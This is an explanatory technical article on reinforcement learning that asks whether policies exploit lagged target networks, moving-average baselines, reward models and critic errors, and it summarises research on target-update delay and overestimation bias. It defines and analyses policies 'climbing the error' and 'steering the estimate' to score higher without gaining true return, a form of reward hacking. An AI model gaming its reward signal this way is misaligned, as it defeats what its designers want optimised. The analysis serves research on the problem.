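# Can a policy exploit lagged or smoothed reward and value estimates in reinforcement learning?

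## Which estimates in reinforcement learning lag, and what would it mean to exploit them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, which gives each available action a probability in each situation, or state. After each action the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train programs that play games or control robots, and to fit language models to human preferences.

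Reinforcement learning algorithms have to judge choices by their long-run reward, which is rarely known at the time, so they rely on estimates. Designers deliberately make several of these estimates lag. A lagging estimate can give a high score to behaviour that no longer earns much reward, and training pushes policies towards high scores. A policy might therefore gain from the lag without earning any more real reward. Few studies test this directly. Most of the evidence comes from related work on errors in value estimates, on reward design and on reward models.

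### A robot at its dock

In an invented example, a cleaning robot starts each run at its dock and earns one point of reward for each piece of litter it picks up. It can turn into the kitchen, where it picks up 4 pieces at once and the run ends. Or it can enter a corridor with no litter and pick up 5 pieces in the workshop one step later.

The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. By the convention in Ahilan's *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a reward k steps ahead is worth γ^k times an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, the kitchen has a return of 4 and the workshop a return of 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the workshop is slightly better.

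*True return* here means the sum of rewards, discounted where stated, that the designer wants maximised and that the policy actually earns. The reward used in training can differ from what the designer cares about even when nothing lags. For example, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained the deep Q-network (DQN) agent on 49 Atari games with every positive reward capped at 1. They acknowledged that the agent could then not distinguish large rewards from small ones.

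A *critic* is a learned estimate of the return that follows a state, or a state and an action. One way to train it is to wait until the run ends and compare the estimate with the return the robot collected. The other is *bootstrapping*, which means training a value estimate on another value estimate. The critic's estimate for "enter the corridor" then moves towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the corridor. If the corridor estimate is 5, which is correct, the estimate for entering moves towards 4.5. If the corridor estimate is still 2, early in training, the estimate for entering moves towards 1.8. Ahilan writes that bootstrapped estimates fluctuate less than whole-run returns but carry over any error in the next estimate.

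The critic only evaluates, so the algorithm also needs a way to change the policy. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) defines *policy gradient* algorithms as those that adjust the policy's parameters step by step in the direction that raises a measure of its performance. In the simplest version, the algorithm raises the probability of each action the robot took in proportion to the return that followed. With returns of 4 for the kitchen and 4.5 for the workshop, every trip makes the robot more likely to take the same route again, and it comes to favor the workshop only because those increases are slightly larger. This makes learning noisy, so algorithms subtract a *baseline*, a number meant to remove what the two returns have in common. If the robot picks each route half the time, its average return from the dock is 4.25. With that as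 the baseline, the workshop scores +0.25 and the kitchen −0.25. These differences are *advantages*, which measure how much better an action did, or is estimated to do, than the baseline. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average update unchanged.

### Where the delay enters

When a neural network is trained by bootstrapping, an update that raises the estimate for one state often raises the estimate for the next state too, because the same parameters produce both. The training target then rises along with the estimate. To address this, Mnih and colleagues cloned the network being trained (the *online network*) every C updates and used the frozen clone (the *target network*) to compute the training targets for the next C updates. They described the effect as an added delay between an update and its influence on the targets, which makes runaway growth and oscillation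 much less likely.

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the periodic copy with a gradual one. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), handles continuous actions such as the torque on a robot's joint. After every update it applies the rule

new target network = τ × online network + (1 − τ) × old target network,

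with τ far below 1, to the parameters of the critic's copy and also to those of a delayed copy of the policy. They granted that the delay might slow learning and judged that the stability greatly outweighed it. At the ends of the range the rule becomes something else: *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) notes that a rate of 0 freezes the target network for good, while a rate of 1 simply copies the online network. (Ahilan puts the weight on the old copy instead, so a setting of 0.995 in that notation is 0.005 in this one.)

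Setting τ to 0.005 became something of a convention. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, used this value on all their control tasks because they found that a large τ could make training unstable and a small one made it slow. They also tried a variant that copies the network outright every 1000 gradient steps. *VaDar* (2026) still applies 0.005 at every gradient step. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, call target networks the de facto standard in value-based reinforcement learning, although they cite several algorithms that don't use them.

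During a policy update, DDPG and soft actor-critic score the policy's actions with the online critic, not the target network. The target network is used to compute the values that the online critic learns to predict, so its lag affects the policy only indirectly, combined with the critic's other errors.

Baselines lag because designers accept a slow estimate to reduce noise. The simplest baseline is a *moving average* of past returns, which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. A fast average would be nearly as noisy as the returns themselves. In tasks that never end, a moving average can also be applied to the rewards. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a running average from every reward before the critic learns from it. In its example, a loop of three states gives a reward of 3 on one transition and nothing on the other two, so the average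 reward is 1. At γ = 0.99 the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so the critic must learn a constant of 100 before it can learn the differences that matter for decisions. With the average subtracted, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also describes an exponential moving average of all observed rewards as the straightforward way to estimate the average, then tests a version that updates it from the critic's prediction errors.

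Designers may also smooth the reward itself by giving the agent the mean of recent measurements, because a single sensor reading or a single day's user ratings would be too erratic to learn from.

Two more sources of delay arise mostly in training language models. A *reward model* is a network trained on human or other judgements to score a policy's outputs. Collecting judgements takes time and money, so developers refit the reward model only occasionally, and between refits the policy may start producing outputs unlike any the judges saw. A *reference policy* is one that the trained policy is penalised for departing from. Developers use it to keep behaviour from changing too far or too fast, so if the reference slowly follows the trained policy, its lag is deliberate.

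### How far a moving average trails

The *lag* of an estimate is the gap between the estimate and the current value of what it estimates, caused by slow updating. For a moving average the size of the gap follows from a short derivation, which is this reference's own. Let the tracked quantity move by v at every step, let the average then cover a fraction τ of the distance to it, and call the remaining gap e. Just before the average moves, the distance is e + v. Just after, a share 1 − τ of that distance is left. The gap stops changing when

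e = (1 − τ)(e + v), which gives e = v(1 − τ)/τ.

For τ = 0.005, the steady gap is 199v, so the average equals the value the tracked quantity had 199 updates earlier. If the quantity then stops moving, the gap shrinks by 0.5% per update, so half of it remains after about 138 updates (ln 2 divided by −ln 0.995) and a twentieth after about 600.

*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that learn to generate objects in proportion to their reward, includes an identity that leads to the same formula. The averaged copy's step equals τ times the gap plus τ times the online network's own step, and setting both steps equal to v gives the formula. The paper also notes that averaging alone does not keep the gap within a fixed multiple of the current update size. After a burst of fast learning, for example, the online network may be almost still while its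 copy remains far behind.

The order of the two updates changes the lag by only one step's movement. If the average moves before the tracked quantity does, the gap is v/τ, or 200v. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* analyses the two orders separately. With periodic copying every 1000 steps, the gap instead climbs from zero to nearly 1000v, drops back, and averages about 500v. If the online network moved at the same speed in both cases, the periodic variant that Haarnoja and colleagues tried would therefore trail about two and a half times as far, on average, as their usual setting.

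The formula is exact for a running average of rewards or returns that drift steadily. For a target network it is only a rough approximation, because the averaging applies to the network's parameters, and its output values may not change in proportion to them. Back-and-forth changes largely cancel in the average, so only sustained drift produces a large lag.

### Three ways to exploit a late estimate

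From here on, a policy *exploits* an estimate when it scores better on it without a matching gain in true return. This differs from the textbook sense of "exploitation", which is choosing the best-known action instead of exploring. Exploiting an estimate doesn't require intent, since an ordinary gradient update is enough to cause it.

A critic can be inaccurate without the policy exploiting it. Lillicrap and colleagues compared their critic's estimates after training with the returns the policy earned in test runs. The estimates were accurate on simple tasks and worse on harder ones, but the algorithm still learned good policies on the harder tasks. To show that a policy exploited a delay, one would need evidence that the score went up, that the true return did not rise as much, and that the slow updating was responsible.

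A policy might exploit a lagged estimate by *climbing the error*, which means that an update moves it towards actions that the estimate overrates. Suppose training makes the robot drive faster in the workshop, so that it now misses two of the five pieces. The workshop route is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, less than the kitchen's 4. But the target network's estimate for the corridor is still 5, so the online critic keeps learning 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the turn into it, and the policy shifts further towards the workshop. As the policy moves from an even split to the workshop alone, its estimated return rises from 4.25 to 4.5, while its true return falls from 3.35 to 2.7. The overestimate lasts until the target network catches up.

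*Repeated credit* occurs when a baseline or running average lags, so one kind of event is reinforced again and again before the estimate catches up. For example, if a shop pays its staff a bonus in every month when sales beat the average of the past year, and a move to a busier street raises sales once and for good, the staff collect bonuses for months because of that one move. In training, a type of run that returns more than a slow baseline earns a positive advantage each time it recurs, long after the higher return has become typical. This need not do any harm, because if the event really is the best option available, the extra credit reinforces the right behavior. It counts as exploitation only when the extra credit entrenches something that earns no more than the alternatives.

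The remaining route is *steering the estimate*, behaviour that moves an estimate so that later behaviour scores better against it. For example, a salesperson whose quota next year depends on this year's sales can benefit from leaving a few orders unsigned in December. The robot would be in the same position if its reward were the litter it collected minus a running average of its past hauls, because a string of poor runs would lower the average and raise the reward for later runs.

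### When the delay can matter

Two conditions narrow down where any of this can happen.

A policy can exploit a lagged estimate only if the lag changes how actions are ranked. Suppose the robot's trips earn their original returns of 4 and 4.5, but its baseline lags at 3.9 instead of 4.25. Both trips now look better than average, at +0.1 and +0.6, but the difference between them is still 0.5, so on average the update favours the workshop as much as before. Similarly, for reward centering in a never-ending task, Naik and colleagues show that an average-reward estimate that is off by k shifts every state's value by the same k/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 shifts all the values by 10, which may slow the critic's learning but does not change the ranking of actions.

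Whether a number changes the ranking of actions depends on where it enters the calculation. If we subtract 1 from the robot's reward at every step, as though centering applied to its short runs, the kitchen trip scores 4 − 1 = 3 and the workshop trip, which takes two steps, scores −1 + 0.9 × (5 − 1) = 2.6. This reverses their order because the subtraction applies twice on the longer route. A target network can change rankings without any such subtraction, since its estimates for different states can be out of date by different amounts, as in the corridor example.

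Steering also requires the optimisation to span the time in which the estimate moves. Holding back reduces reward now and helps only once the estimate has fallen, so the quantity that training maximises has to include that later period. Mnih and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. If a moving average with τ = 0.005 updates once per step, it needs about 138 steps to cover half the distance to a new level, and by then a reward counts for 0.99^138, or about a quarter of its original value. Steering could still be worthwhile at that discount. The obstacle is often greater, because many baselines and all target networks move between training updates, whereas the return in an episodic task adds up rewards within a single episode. An update computed from one episode therefore contains no term for that episode's effect on the next one's baseline. Climbing the error and repeated credit don't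 depend on such later effects, because the mistaken score is already in the update that acts on it.

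## How far does a target network fall behind, and what does the delay cost?

A target network that is thousands of updates behind can still give nearly correct values if learning has almost finished, while even a fresh copy can be badly wrong early in training. The harm from the delay therefore depends on how the errors in the values shrink from one copy to the next.

### One Bellman step per copy

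The clearest case is *tabular Q-learning*, which stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair, so changing one estimate doesn't change the others. Q-learning bootstraps from the next action with the highest estimated value, and with periodic copying, the frozen copy supplies that action's value.

Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, treat periodic copying as two nested loops. The inner loop makes K updates while the copy stays frozen. Because its targets don't change as the estimates are trained, the inner loop solves an ordinary regression problem by averaging noisy samples of a fixed quantity. With a suitable step size and unlimited updates, each estimate would converge to the expected reward plus γ times the frozen copy's best value for the next state. Replacing every estimate with this value is one *Bellman step*. The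 outer loop copies the result into the target and restarts the inner loop.

Let E(n) be the largest error in any estimate at the nth copy, measured against the true values under the best policy. An exact Bellman step would leave an error of at most γE(n), because the copy's errors enter the new estimates only after multiplication by γ. The inner loop stops after K updates, however, so it misses the exact step by some amount. If η(n) is the expected size of the largest miss, then on average

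E(n+1) ≤ γE(n) + η(n).

The first term is error inherited from the old copy, and the second is fitting error that the latest period adds.

Suppose the fitting were perfect, so that η(n) = 0. At γ = 0.99, the bound then falls by only 1% per copy, and a hundredfold reduction takes ln 100 / −ln 0.99, or about 458 copies. At one copy per 10,000 updates, that is 4.6 million updates. At γ = 0.9, about 44 copies are enough. (This arithmetic and the examples that follow are this reference's own.)

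Some tasks are this slow. A task with a single state that gives 1 point per step forever has a true value of 100 at γ = 0.99. An estimate that starts at 0 reaches 1 in the first period, 1.99 in the second, and about 99 only in the 458th. Estimates converge much sooner in short tasks, because each copy lets a reward affect the estimate one step further back. The cleaning robot needs two periods, one to learn that the corridor is worth 5 and another to learn that entering it is worth 4.5.

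Gradual copying causes a similar delay. If the online estimate in the one-state task always fitted its current target perfectly, each update would multiply the target's error by 1 − τ(1 − γ). With τ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.99995, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 92,000 updates, roughly as many as with an outright copy every 200 updates. Real networks take longer because they don't fit each target instantly.

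### The delay does not change where learning ends

In the tabular case, the delay cannot mislead the policy for ever. Suppose that all the values have stopped changing. The copy must then equal the online estimates, because otherwise the next copy, or the next small averaging step, would change it. The online estimates must also fit the targets computed from that copy. Together these conditions give

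Q(s, a) = expected reward + γ × expected best value of Q in the next state.

Only the true values satisfy this equation. A Bellman step brings any two different sets of estimates closer together, so it cannot leave both unchanged. Neither K nor τ appears in the equation, so as long as the target keeps updating, the delay affects only the path the estimates take to the true values and how fast they get there. This argument restates a standard property of Bellman steps in this report's own words.

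So a delayed copy can rank the wrong action highest only while values are still changing. Even then, if no estimate is off by more than E, a worse action can look better than the best one only when their true values differ by at most 2E, since one estimate may be too high by E and the other too low by E. The robot's two routes are worth 4 and 4.5, so once every error is below 0.25, the robot chooses correctly however old its target is.

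Value estimates can keep changing for a long time, though. If the step size never shrinks, sampling noise keeps disturbing them. In algorithms such as DDPG, the critic estimates the return of the current policy, so each change to the policy also changes the quantity being estimated.

### How often should the copy be refreshed?

Copying more often reduces the delay but leaves less time to average out noise. If every period adds the same fitting error η, the bound on E settles at η/(1 − γ), which is 100η at γ = 0.99. Weissmann and colleagues prove that the fitting error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K when the step size falls at a suitable rate within each period.

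To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose γ = 0.99, the initial error is 100, each period adds a fitting error of 10/√K, and there are 10 million updates in total.

| Updates per copy | Copies | Left from the initial error | Accumulated fitting error | Bound on final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 36.6 | 2.0 | 38.6 |

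With the shortest period, nearly all the remaining error comes from noise. With the longest, most of it comes from the delay.

No fixed period is ideal throughout training. Every later copy shrinks an early fitting error by a further factor of γ, so a rough fit at the start costs little, while a rough fit at the end stays in the result. Weissmann and colleagues therefore make each period longer than the last by a factor of γ^(−2/3). The exponent follows from a short calculation. If m copies are still to come, one extra update in the current period lowers the final error by an amount proportional to γ^m × K^(−3/2). The updates are best spread when an extra one is worth the same in every period, which makes K proportional to γ^(2m/3). At γ = 0.99 the period then doubles about every 103 copies. (Their detailed theorem uses (1 + γ)/2 in place of γ, which doubles the period about every 207 copies.)

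They compare the number of samples needed to bring the expected largest error below ε. Let ξ be the lowest probability with which the algorithm samples any state-action pair at a given step. Up to constant factors, the best fixed period needs

log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (ξ²(1 − γ)⁴ε² log(2/(1 + γ)))

samples, and the growing schedule needs

1 / (ξ²(1 − γ)⁵ε²).

When γ is close to 1, 1/log(2/(1 + γ)) is close to 2/(1 − γ), so the two bounds differ mainly by the logarithm in the first bound's numerator. For example, at γ = 0.99, tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the first bound by 125 and the second by 100. Weissmann and colleagues concede that the worst-case gain looks marginal, and they use experiments to argue that it can be larger in practice.

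The main experiment used a 4 × 4 grid with 52 state-action pairs. The average reward is −0.015 for leaving an ordinary square and 1 for leaving the goal. Leaving a bomb square gives a reward of −3. In one region, the reward is either −2.1 or 2.0 with equal probability. Its average is slightly worse than an ordinary square's, but a few lucky samples can make the region look attractive. The algorithm sampled all pairs uniformly, and the results were averaged over 50 random seeds.

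At γ = 0.9, the error stalled at a fairly high level with fixed periods of 1,000 and 10,000 updates. Of the fixed periods, only 100,000 brought it down to around 0.1. Schedules that lengthened the period during training reached the lowest errors. At γ = 0.95, a schedule that started at 1,000 could still leave a substantial error, while one that started at 100,000 did as well as the best fixed period, so lengthening the period didn't fully make up for a poor starting point. Policies learned with large errors also had low scores.

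These results suggest that the delay does not cause every misleading value. Ordinary Q-learning failed when the target was refreshed after every update, which Weissmann and colleagues attribute to severe early overestimation caused by a large constant step size. A longer delay gave the noise time to average out. In this task, a policy that exploits errors in the value estimates would have had more error to exploit with the fresher target.

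The team also trained DQN on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, using plain stochastic gradient descent to stay close to the theory. Across the two tasks, runs with short update periods sometimes failed outright, those with medium periods could learn quickly and then stall, and those with long periods learned slowly but succeeded. Lengthening the period during training helped runs that began with a short one and did not harm those that began with a long one. The Lunar Lander results illustrate the idea but don't test the theorem, because the theory doesn't cover neural networks or the adaptive optimisers that usually train them.

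A schedule fixed in advance can still waste updates. Weissmann and colleagues therefore sketch a rule that refreshes the target network once the average gap between estimates and targets falls below a threshold. In a first test on the grid, the rule shortened needlessly long periods between refreshes.

### What changes with function approximation

Value estimates in a neural network share parameters, unlike those in a table, so they can undergo the runaway growth that target networks were introduced to prevent. The risk is greatest in *off-policy* training, where the data come from a different policy than the one whose value the critic is learning.

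*Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) was an early attempt to explain why a separate target helps. It proved convergence results for a family of algorithms that estimate a fixed policy's value using a target variable. In some simulations, these algorithms converged better than the standard method. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, extended the theory to off-policy data and nonlinear networks, again for evaluating a fixed policy.

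Their analysis treats k online updates followed by a copy as a single update of the target network. A *fixed point* is a set of parameters at which the average update is zero when the online and target networks are identical. Delaying the copy doesn't move the fixed points. The values at a fixed point can still be wrong if the network can't represent the true values exactly, but the delay doesn't cause that error. However, a nonlinear network may have several fixed points, and it seems possible that the length of the delay influences which one training reaches.

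To show how the delay can stabilise learning, Fellows and colleagues derive an upper bound C on the factor by which one period multiplies the average distance to a fixed point, leaving noise aside:

C = qA + (1 + q)B, where q = |1 − αλ|^(k−1).

α is the step size and λ reflects the curvature of the inner regression problem. A measures how much a single ordinary update, with no delay, can increase the distance, and B measures this for a period in which the network fits the frozen target perfectly. If A is above 1, ordinary updates may diverge. As k grows, q shrinks towards zero and C approaches B, so the process can be stable as long as B is below 1.

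For one of their plots, Fellows and colleagues set B to 0.85 and capped A at 1.5. When A is 1.5, C falls below 1 once q is below 0.15/2.35, or about 0.064. If αλ is 0.01, a value chosen here for illustration, this requires at least 275 updates between copies. Shorter periods might also work, because C is only an upper bound.

If B is 1 or more, the bound cannot guarantee stability for any period. Fellows and colleagues show that adding a penalty can always bring B below 1. The penalty is zero when the two networks match, so it does not move the fixed points. Fellows and colleagues contrast it with the regularisation in a 2021 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which does move them.

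The benefit of the delay also disappears if the step size shrinks to zero over training, because the online network then barely moves between copies, and k updates against a frozen target are almost the same as k ordinary updates. If the step size stays above zero, the delay can help, but noise keeps the estimates from settling on the fixed point, and they only stay within some distance of it.

Fellows and colleagues tested this on Baird's counterexample, a small problem built to make off-policy learning diverge. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, which the linear estimator can represent exactly. Refreshing the target too often still made the estimates diverge. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, they diverged when the target was refreshed after every update, diverged more slowly with periods of 5 and 10 updates, and converged with periods of 500 or more.

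### Using the online network to spot stale targets

If the delay helps overall but harms some updates, an algorithm could try to skip the harmful ones. Pleiss and colleagues do this by comparing the target network with the online network for each *transition*, a recorded step made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

They first checked whether the online network can be used to predict the target network's next parameters. They trained DQN on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and compared the two networks' parameters at points between target updates. In 97.8% of these snapshots, the online network was closer to the next target network than the current target network was. On average, its distance from the next target network was about a third smaller.

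Their method calculates two errors for each transition. Let d be the gap between the current estimate and a target computed with the target network, and let u be the same gap with a target computed by the online network. If the two have the same sign and d is no larger than u in size, the transition gets a full alignment score of 1. Otherwise, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

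|u| / (|u| + |u − d|).

After the robot has started to drive too fast in the workshop, the target network still values the corridor at 5, so its target for turning into it is 4.5. Suppose the online network has already lowered the corridor's value to 3, which gives a target of 2.7. If the current estimate for turning in is 4, then d is +0.5 and u is −1.3. The errors have opposite signs, and the score is 1.3/3.1, or 0.42. If the current estimate is 2, both errors are positive, but d is 2.5 and u is only 0.7. The score drops to 0.28 because the old target would push the estimate much too far.

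For each update, the algorithm draws more transitions than it needs and keeps those with the highest scores. It still trains on the target network's values and uses the online network only to choose transitions. In the example, it would tend to postpone updates that overvalue the workshop because the corridor estimate is outdated.

In the main experiments, the method drew twice as many transitions as it used. On ten Atari games, it raised the peak score of a DQN variant by a median of 38%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 4% to 99%. It raised the peak in eight games and took about 3% more time. Training the DQN variant on twice as many transitions without the method left its performance about the same, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain.

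On six continuous-control tasks, adding the method to soft actor-critic raised the average normalised area under the learning curve from 0.640 to 0.705. This measure increases with both learning speed and final score. Training took about 18% longer, and performance was slightly worse on one task, Walker2d.

Pleiss and colleagues also varied the delay. In the MinAtar games, copying weights to the target network every 10,000 updates instead of every 1,000 lowered DQN's average on the same measure from 0.292 to 0.226. With their selection rule, the average fell only from 0.420 to 0.411. This is fairly direct evidence that a long delay slows learning and that choosing transitions by agreement can offset much of the slowdown. It is weaker evidence about exploitation, because the comparison measures scores and not whether policies moved towards overrated actions.

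The rule may also help for reasons other than freshness, since it changes which transitions the network learns from. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the updates and that the two networks can agree on a wrong value. They don't guarantee that the altered sampling is harmless in general. Reversing the rule, so that the algorithm kept the least aligned transitions, cut DQN's performance by 72%.

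### Can an algorithm do without the delayed copy?

Removing the target network worked well in one setting where the agent learned only from its latest experience. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (Vasan, Elsayed and colleagues, 2024) introduced Action Value Gradient (AVG), an algorithm for robots with little memory. AVG has no *replay buffer*, which would store past transitions for reuse. It updates the policy and critic from each new transition and then discards that transition.

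AVG rescales its observations, the activity in the network's last hidden layer and the critic's errors. Without this rescaling, the critic's updates could become extremely large and learning failed. Vasan and colleagues tried adding a target network with values of τ between 0 and 1 and found no benefit. Only large values, which keep the target network close to the online network, did about as well as using no target network.

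On several simulated tasks, AVG performed comparably to soft actor-critic with a full replay buffer, but it trained for 10 million steps, compared with 1 million for the baseline. Vasan and colleagues name low sample efficiency as their method's main limitation. AVG's success therefore doesn't show that algorithms that reuse old data can safely drop the target network.

Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) later tested that case on 15 Atari games in *Bridging the Performance-Gap Between Target-Free and Target-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Removing DQN's target network reduced the area under the learning curve by 60%, but by only 10% when both versions used layer normalisation, which rescales activity inside the network. Much of the target network's apparent value in this test therefore depended on the design of the rest of the network.

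They also tried a compromise that keeps a frozen copy of only the last layer and takes all earlier layers from the online network. Without layer normalisation, this reduced the loss from 60% to 18%. The targets still shifted a little after each update because the earlier layers changed, but they shifted less than with no frozen layers.

To get past the limit of one Bellman step per copy, Vincent and colleagues gave the network several output layers, or heads, and trained each to predict the target computed from the one before it. The network could then work on several successive Bellman steps at once. With ten heads and layer normalisation, this method had a 6% larger area under the learning curve on the 15 Atari games than a full target network did, and it used about half as many parameters.

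The same design helped when the agent learned from a fixed Atari dataset, where it reduced the loss from 26% to 6%. On seven difficult control tasks, freezing only the last layer recovered the performance lost by removing the target network, and adding more heads brought no further gain. In the word game Wordle, with a small language model, removing the target network did no significant harm, and the ten-head version did more than 5% better than the original. The best number of heads varied between settings. With 50 heads, performance on the 15 Atari games declined again, perhaps because the shared layers couldn't support that many Bellman steps at once.

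## Does the policy exploit the delay or the critic's errors?

A delayed target network leaves some values out of date, but an outdated value lowers the true return only if the policy acts on it. This is likely in algorithms such as DDPG, because each update moves the policy (called the *actor*) towards actions to which the critic assigns higher values. Some of those actions are better, but the critic overestimates the value of others. Delay can cause this overestimation, but so can noise or a lack of data.

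### Choosing the highest estimate

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, start from a result that Thrun and Schwartz published in 1993. If every value Q(s, a) carries a random error ε that averages zero, then

E[max over a of (Q(s, a) + ε)] ≥ max over a of Q(s, a),

where E is the average over the errors. The highest estimate is often highest partly because its error happens to be positive.

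Take the robot's two routes, worth 4 and 4.5, and suppose that the critic is off by +1 or −1 on each, independently and with equal probability. Four cases are then equally likely. (This example and the others with the robot are this reference's own.)

| Kitchen estimate | Workshop estimate | Highest estimate | True return of the chosen route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
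| 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| **Average: 4** | **4.5** | **4.875** | **4.375** |

Each estimate is right on average, yet the critic predicts 4.875 for the chosen route and the robot earns 4.375.

The gap widens when the data cover some actions poorly. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the errors can vary far more for actions that are rare in the data. If the robot seldom visits the kitchen and the error there is ±3, the highest estimate averages 5.75 while the robot earns 4.25. Bootstrapping then uses the inflated estimate as a training target, which raises the estimated values of earlier states too.

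### The same bias without an explicit maximum

DDPG's actor outputs a single action for each state instead of comparing all the available actions. The *deterministic policy gradient* adjusts the policy's parameters to move this action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues asked whether these small steps also lead to overestimation.

The argument compares two updates of the same small length, both starting from the current policy. One follows the learned critic and produces policy A. The other follows the true value function and produces policy B, but it is hypothetical because the true values are unknown during training. The true value of A or B here is the return from taking that policy's action once and then following the current policy, averaged over the states that the current policy visits.

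1. If the step is small enough, the critic scores A at least as high as B, because A's update went in the critic's steepest direction.
2. For the same reason, the true value of B is at least as high as that of A.
3. Assume that the critic does not underestimate B on average.

Putting these together gives

critic's score of A ≥ critic's score of B ≥ true value of B ≥ true value of A.

So the critic overrates the policy that training actually produces, or at best rates it correctly.

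The third step is an assumption, and the conclusion can fail without it, since a critic whose estimates are far too low everywhere may underestimate A as well. The argument also relies on equal step lengths. For ordinary gradients, whose lengths differ, Fujimoto and colleagues need the stricter condition that the critic is correct on average for policies along the first part of the path towards B. The argument doesn't involve delay, and it applies to critic errors of any origin.

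An actor can get worse by following a critic that is exactly right about the current action, because the update depends on the critic's slope. Suppose the robot's true return in the workshop is 5 − 2(v − 1)², where v is its speed, and the critic adds an error of v − 1. At v = 1, the critic's estimate is correct and the robot's speed is already the best one. But the estimate keeps rising until v = 1.25, where it is 5.125 and the true return is 4.875, so an actor that follows the critic to that speed loses 0.125 in true return. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) also warns that an aggressive actor might exploit spuriously large gradients in the critic.

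One such update may do little harm. Fujimoto and colleagues were concerned about a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor takes it more often, and later targets include its inflated value.

### The 2018 measurements

To see whether this happened in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, where simulated robots with one and two legs learn to move. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with a *Monte Carlo* estimate of the true value, which they got by running the current policy for 1,000 episodes from states in the replay buffer and averaging the discounted returns. The critic clearly overestimated the true value on both tasks.

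Fujimoto and colleagues also tried using the delay to reduce overestimation. They adapted Double DQN so that the current policy chose the next action and the target network valued it. If the current and target networks had made independent errors, the target network would often have given a lower value to an action that the current network overrated. But the overestimation stayed about as large as DDPG's. They attribute this to the slow-changing policy, which left the two networks too similar. Most of the overestimation was therefore probably present in both networks, so the delay between them probably doesn't explain it.

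Another experiment on Hopper compared target networks updated with τ = 1, which removes the delay, to ones updated with τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01. When a network changes steadily, the two delayed targets lag it by 9 and 99 updates, according to the formula derived earlier. The researchers tracked the estimated value of a randomly selected state, once with a fixed policy and once with a policy that kept learning from the current critic.

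With the fixed policy, the values fluctuated more at τ = 1, but all three settings converged similarly. The values diverged only when the target moved fast and the policy was also changing in response to the critic.

Slower targets reduced the error available to exploit, even though they made the critic less current. This suggests that the actor wasn't mainly exploiting old values, because the slowest target should then have done the most damage. However, this was only one task, and the plot showed an estimated value, not the policy's return. Comparing a learning policy with a fixed one also doesn't fully separate maximisation from poor coverage, because a learning policy may choose actions that are rare in the stored data as it changes.

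Later work showed that training with fast targets doesn't always diverge. *CrossQ* (2019) normalised the networks' internal activity using a mixture of stored transitions and the current policy's actions, which stabilised both tested algorithms enough to train without target networks. In *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025) removed the target network from a related design that also fixed the size of some of the network's weights. The removal made no significant difference on the 10 tasks of MyoSuite, a set of simulated muscle-control problems, but it significantly reduced performance on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They conclude that the design isn't inherently unstable without a target network, although some tasks still need one.

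### How the delay reaches the actor

The actor follows the online critic, so the target network's delay affects the actor only through the critic's training targets. Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the critic being trained, the critic that supplies targets and the critic that guides the actor would be identical if learning were exact.

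A short derivation, this reference's own, shows how much of the online critic's error comes directly from the delay. Let e(s, a) be the critic's estimate minus the current policy's true value, and let f(s, a) be the amount by which the critic exceeds its average training target. Let g be the target network's estimate minus the online critic's estimate for the same state and action. For the next state s′ and the policy's action a′ there,

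e(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ × average of [g(s′, a′) + e(s′, a′)].

Applying the same equation to e(s′, a′), and so on along the run, gives

e = discounted sum of all f from now on + discounted sum of all g from the next step on.

Fujimoto and colleagues derive a similar sum with a single residual at each step. This section splits that residual into a fitting error, f, and a lag gap, g. In DDPG, the next action also comes from a delayed copy of the policy, which would add another lag term. For soft actor-critic, the values would have to include its bonus for random behaviour.

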